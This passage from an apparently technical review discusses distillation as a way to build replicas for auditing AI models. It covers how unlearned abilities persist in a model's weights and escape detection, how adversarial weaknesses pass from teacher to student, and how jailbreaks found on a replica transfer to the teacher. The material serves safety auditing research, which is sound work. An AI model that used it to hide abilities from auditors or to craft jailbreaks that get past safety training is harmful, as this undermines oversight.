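A teacher may also have an ability that it never displays. Developers sometimes use unlearning to stop a model from showing dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge often remains in the weights, and a little retraining brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when such a model becomes a teacher.

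In one experiment, Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean from models that had learned both English and Korean. In another, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In each case, they first applied a standard unlearning method, then trained a student with random starting weights to match the resulting model's outputs.

Finally, they retrained teacher and student on the missing skill and measured how fast each recovered it. The students generally recovered it much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never been trained on it. The students had copied their teachers' behavior without acquiring the ability the teachers still retained. The exceptions were students whose teachers had unlearned the skill poorly, so that enough of it remained in the teachers' outputs for the students to learn.

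Two models can match closely on ordinary measures of agreement even when only one has a hidden ability. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model without teaching it an unwanted skill, then used its outputs to train two students. One student started from random weights and the other from a model that had the skill. Both ended up giving almost the same outputs as their teacher, but the second student relearned the skill much faster than the first learned it.

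An auditor might therefore retrain a replica on a dangerous skill, see that it learns no faster than a model that never had the skill, and wrongly conclude that the teacher doesn't have it either. Subliminal learning shows that some hidden traits reach students through unrelated outputs, but an auditor can't assume that a particular ability will.

Matching hidden states might transfer more of a suppressed ability than matching outputs, because the teacher's hidden states may contain traces of the ability that never reach its outputs. Lee and colleagues matched only outputs, so their results don't show whether this happens. Even if such traces exist, a student trained on English text could match the teacher's hidden states perfectly on that text without acquiring the parts of the network that process Korean.

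Lee and colleagues also started students from copies of the suppressed teacher with partly randomised weights, then repaired these copies by distillation. The more they randomised the weights, the more slowly the student relearned the missing skill. A replica built from the teacher's own weights is therefore more likely to retain abilities that were suppressed in the teacher, though they may be as hard to detect in the replica as in the teacher.

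## Tests on adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network change its answer. Unlike a planted trigger, it exploits a weakness that nobody put in the network. An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel raises the loss most, and a person often can't see the difference. The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safety training.

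Tests on adversarial inputs can check three things: whether a student is as robust as its teacher, meaning that altered inputs fool it no more often; whether the same inputs fool both; and whether both give the same wrong answer when fooled. Suppose a teacher and three students classify four altered photographs of cats.

| Picture | Teacher | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
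| 1 | dog | cat | fox | dog |
| 2 | fox | cat | dog | fox |
| 3 | cat | dog | cat | cat |
| 4 | cat | fox | cat | cat |

All four networks get two pictures wrong, so they are equally robust. But an auditor who searched student A for weaknesses would find pictures 3 and 4, which don't fool the teacher, and miss pictures 1 and 2, which do. With student B, the auditor would find the right pictures but expect the wrong consequences, which matters if one mistake is harmless and another is dangerous. Only student C would show the auditor what the teacher does. An audit by replica therefore depends on the second and third questions, and the first mainly matters to developers who want to use the student.

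### Robust students can be poor replicas

Much of the research concerns robustness, because developers want small models that are hard to fool. Ordinary distillation may produce a student that is easy to fool, so *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) combines it with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on altered inputs. The method shows the student an altered image and trains it to give the answer that the teacher gave to the original, as Lamb, Brunel and colleagues explain in *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023). The resulting students were sometimes more robust than networks of the same design that had adversarial training without a teacher. *DARD* (2025) is a recent method of the same kind.

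This training can hide the weaknesses an auditor is looking for. If an alteration makes the teacher mistake a cat for a dog, the student still learns to answer "cat".

### Images made to fool the teacher

Two networks can share a weakness even if neither learned from the other. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) that the alterations that fool a model span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two different models share a significant fraction of this space. To find out whether a student inherits weaknesses from its teacher, researchers therefore have to compare it with an independent network trained without a teacher.

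In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for output matching, the middle-layer hints of FitNets, and contrastive matching. Contrastive matching trains the student's late hidden state for an image to resemble the teacher's for the same image and to differ from the teacher's for images of other classes. All the students also learned from labels.

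Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 test photographs to fool each teacher. They succeeded with about 85% and showed those images to the students. With a 50-layer teacher and an 18-layer student trained on ImageNet, 44.2% of the images fooled the independent student and 48% to 52% fooled the distilled students. The differences between independent and distilled students were mostly larger on CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage of the teacher's adversarial images that also fooled each student.

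| Student's training | Wide ResNet to ShuffleNet | VGG-13 to VGG-8 | ResNet-50 to MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.2 | 42.4 | 36.6 |
| Output matching | 48.6 | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Hints | 62.6 | 49.8 | 43.9 |
| Contrastive matching | 49.4 | 54.7 | 46.1 |

Every method passed on some of the teacher's weaknesses. Hints passed on many more than output matching did in the first pair, but about as many in the other two, so these results don't establish that matching hidden states generally passes on more. Even in the best case, more than a third of the images that fooled the teacher didn't change the student's answer.

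To check whether distillation had simply made the students easier to fool, Ojha and colleagues made adversarial images for an unrelated network. These fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The inherited weakness also appeared in students whose accuracy distillation hadn't improved, but not when the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network. In a related comparison of these two designs, distillation made the student's hidden states more like the teacher's only at the output layer.

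### How weaknesses can pass through ordinary inputs

The students inherited a response to adversarial images without seeing any in training. Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, which answers "yes" when its score w·x + b is positive. Suppose the teacher's score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 2. On the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), its scores are 2, 4 and 1, so it answers "yes" each time. A student trained only on those answers could match them by always answering "yes".

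A student trained to match the scores has three equations for three unknowns. The first gives b = 2, and the others then give weights of 2 and −1, the same as the teacher's. The student now answers "no" on (0, 3), as the teacher does, although every training example was a "yes". Because the two models give the same answer on every input, they are fooled by the same alterations.

Deep networks have no such guarantee, because many different networks can give the same scores on any finite set of inputs, but the effect still seems to occur in part. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on plain handwritten digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it into a student of the same design using only the plain digits. They scored the overlap between the two networks' decisions on artificial images, each made by blending three real images. A score of 1 means identical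 decisions.

| Student's training | Plain digits | Coloured digits | Digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Output matching | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Hints | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Contrastive matching | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

On plain digits, the student trained with hints was no closer to its teacher than the output-matched student, but it was clearly closer on both unfamiliar kinds of input. This is encouraging for replicas with matched hidden states, though the networks were tiny and the student was as large as its teacher.

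Hints did worse in a test with larger networks. Ojha and colleagues trained a 50-layer teacher to ignore changes in colour, and it gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. An 18-layer student trained without the teacher did so 71.3% of the time, compared with 82.1% after output matching and 79.5% after contrastive matching. Hints were ineffective when they matched a middle layer but worked better when they matched later layers. They suggest this is because the layers above a matched middle layer can still work differently from the teacher's.

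### The same wrong answer

A fooling rate measures how often alterations change a network's answer, not which wrong answer it gives. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes images that produce the same chosen mistake in a model and its copies, but not in models trained independently. A model's owner could use these images to recognise a stolen copy. To find them, the owner trains several copies and several independent models, then searches for images that separate the two groups. The images show that a student can inherit a specific mistake on an adversarial input, but not how often this happens with other adversarial inputs, because the search selects for that property.

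There is better evidence about ordinary inputs. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 networks and measured agreement separately on inputs that the teacher got right and wrong. One teacher was a small language model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. Output matching into a student of half its width raised agreement by up to 1.9 percentage points where the teacher was right and 6.3 points where it was wrong, compared with the best undistilled or dummy-taught student. (The dummy teacher gave every answer the same probability.)

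Hidden-state matching produced the same imbalance, and the effect was stronger at a later layer than at an earlier one. But it didn't make students copy the teacher more closely overall than output matching did. Students disagreed with the teacher on about 25% of characters without distillation, 20.4% after matching the later layer and 18.2% after matching outputs.

The loss itself helps to explain the imbalance. With a temperature of 1, the gradient on the student's logit for a wrong label is

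p_student − α · p_teacher

where α is the weight of output matching. If α is 0.9 and the teacher gives a wrong label a probability of 0.3, training pushes the student towards 0.27 on that label, whereas the task loss alone would push it towards zero. Part of the imbalance may also be a ceiling effect, since two competent models already agree on most inputs that the teacher gets right.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted a mistake in a teacher by training it on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". They then counted each model's completions of "th" on normal text.

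| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Student without distillation | 106 | 665 |
| Output matching, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Output matching, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
| Output matching, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

(The undistilled student's 106 probably come from words such as "that".) With enough weight on the teacher, the student copied the mistake almost completely. Mason-Williams and colleagues present this as a danger of distillation, but an auditor wants a replica to copy the teacher's mistakes. This mistake was easy to copy, though, because it affected one of the most common words in English. The triggers that Mansurov and colleagues planted were absent from the distillation data and transferred much less reliably.

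### Searching for disagreements

An auditor with access to both networks can search directly for inputs that separate them. Lamb and colleagues call an input x an adversarial disagreement example if teacher and student agree on it but disagree on some slightly altered version x′:

c_T(x) = c_S(x), but c_T(x′) ≠ c_S(x′) for some x′ within a distance ε of x

Here c_T and c_S are the teacher's and student's answers. In the photograph tests, an ε of 8/255 means no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The definition covers alterations that fool only the teacher, which an audit of the student would miss, and alterations that fool only the student, which would raise a false alarm.

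Lamb and colleagues also measure how far apart the two networks' probabilities can get:

δ = the largest gap between teacher and student on any class, for any x′ within ε of x

Calculating δ exactly is usually too hard, so researchers bound it from both sides. A search for the worst alteration gives a lower bound, because δ, the largest possible gap, is at least as large as any gap the search finds. For an upper bound, they enclose each neuron's response between straight lines and calculate a range that must contain each network's probabilities. If the teacher's probability for "cat" must lie between 0.6 and 0.8 and the student's between 0.5 and 0.9, their gap on "cat" can't exceed 0.3. As in the proofs for compressed networks, calculating the two networks' ranges separately can make the upper bound much too high.

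The tests used students whose teachers had already had adversarial training. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, where the students were about 48% smaller than the teacher. Agreement is the share of test images on which the student and teacher gave the same answer and the search found no alteration that made their answers differ.

| Student's training | Agreement, ε = 4/255 | Agreement, ε = 8/255 | Agreement, ε = 20/255 |
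|---|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 60% | 42% | 13% |
| The 2019 robust method | 67% | 61% | 31% |
| Faithful distillation | 80% | 71% | 43% |

At each training step, Lamb and colleagues' own method, faithful distillation, searches for the alteration that makes student and teacher differ most, and trains the student to match the teacher's response to the altered image. If the alteration fools the teacher, the student learns to make the same mistake. In principle, this makes faithful distillation the most suitable of the three methods for building replicas. But Lamb and colleagues used only robust teachers, which usually give the same answer for the altered and original images, so they didn't test the case that matters most to an auditor, a teacher that is easily fooled. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a variant of the 2019 method had slightly higher agreement than faithful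 distillation.

The guarantees were useful only for very small alterations. At 4/255, the search found an average gap of 0.19 for the faithful student, and the proof showed that the average could not exceed 0.47. At 12/255, the proven limit averaged 0.99, which rules out almost nothing.

A more thorough search may find a larger gap between student and teacher. On some clothing pictures, the number of search steps (1, 10, 25 or 50) affected which of two students looked closer to the teacher. An auditor who finds no disagreement may therefore have stopped searching too early.

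### Passing on robustness through hidden states

In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) used hidden states to transfer robustness to corrupted images. They trained teachers to recognise images despite noise, blur and other corruptions, then trained students only on clean images from a different dataset. The students' loss combined the ordinary task loss with 1 − CKA between one teacher layer and one student layer.

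CKA matching raised accuracy on clean and corrupted images by an average of 4.5 percentage points when the teacher had been trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the student was being trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For one design, accuracy was 51.3% before the transfer, 51.5% after hints and 54.8% after CKA matching. The method also worked when the teacher was 25 times smaller than the student, although a replica is usually smaller than its teacher.

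In the ICLR 2026 version, Pogoncheff and Beyeler report gains of up to 18% over the next best method. This figure is probably relative, since the 2025 version reported 16% even though the largest lead in its main comparison was 2.8 percentage points, from 21.3% to 24.1%.

They also studied 432 pairs of teachers and students to find out which teachers work best, and found three properties that predict success:

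- Task relevance is how accurately a simple probe can read the student's classes from the teacher's hidden states.
- Behavioural relevance is how well the teacher's features still predict the class when an image is corrupted.
- Complementary knowledge is the share of images that a probe on the teacher's hidden states classifies correctly and a probe on the student's own gets wrong.

Together, these explained between 74% and 86% of the variation in the students' accuracy on corrupted images, depending on the student's dataset. Behavioural relevance alone explained more than half.

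BIRD shows that a student can acquire a general property by matching hidden states on inputs that never display it. It doesn't show that the student and teacher respond alike to any particular image, and they couldn't have given the same answers because they chose from different classes. The corruptions were also random or generic, whereas an adversarial alteration targets one network.

### From the replica back to the teacher

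Ojha and colleagues made images to fool the teacher and tried them on the student. An auditor would do the reverse, making inputs that fool the student and trying them on the teacher. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) provides evidence on this direction for language models. Across 20 open-weight models, jailbreaks transferred more predictably between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. No pair with highly similar representations had weak transfer, although some less similar pairs had strong transfer.

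Angell and colleagues trained a student model on a teacher's harmless replies. This made the two models' representations more similar, and attacks found on the student then worked more often on the teacher. The result supports using replicas to look for weaknesses. The greater similarity may not have caused the increase, though, because distillation also changes the student in other ways. They did not train on the teacher's hidden states, so it is unknown whether doing so would make attacks transfer even more often.

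A small replica may also have weaknesses that the large model lacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks exploit the overlap between features that share dimensions, and that the arrangement of those features predicts which changes to an input succeed. A student narrower than its teacher has to arrange its features differently, so some of them may overlap in ways that the teacher's do not. An auditor can identify attacks that work only on the student by trying each one on the teacher.

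Weaknesses that the teacher has but the replica lacks are harder to deal with. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the teacher has a certain kind of weakness, and that a replica would inherit it half the time, roughly the rate for individual images in the ImageNet test. Even if a search of the replica missed nothing, finding no weakness would lower the estimate only to 33%. If the search found an inherited weakness only half the time, the estimate would be 43%. The auditor could measure the rate of inheritance on weaknesses already known in the teacher, but the rate might be lower for kinds that nobody has found.
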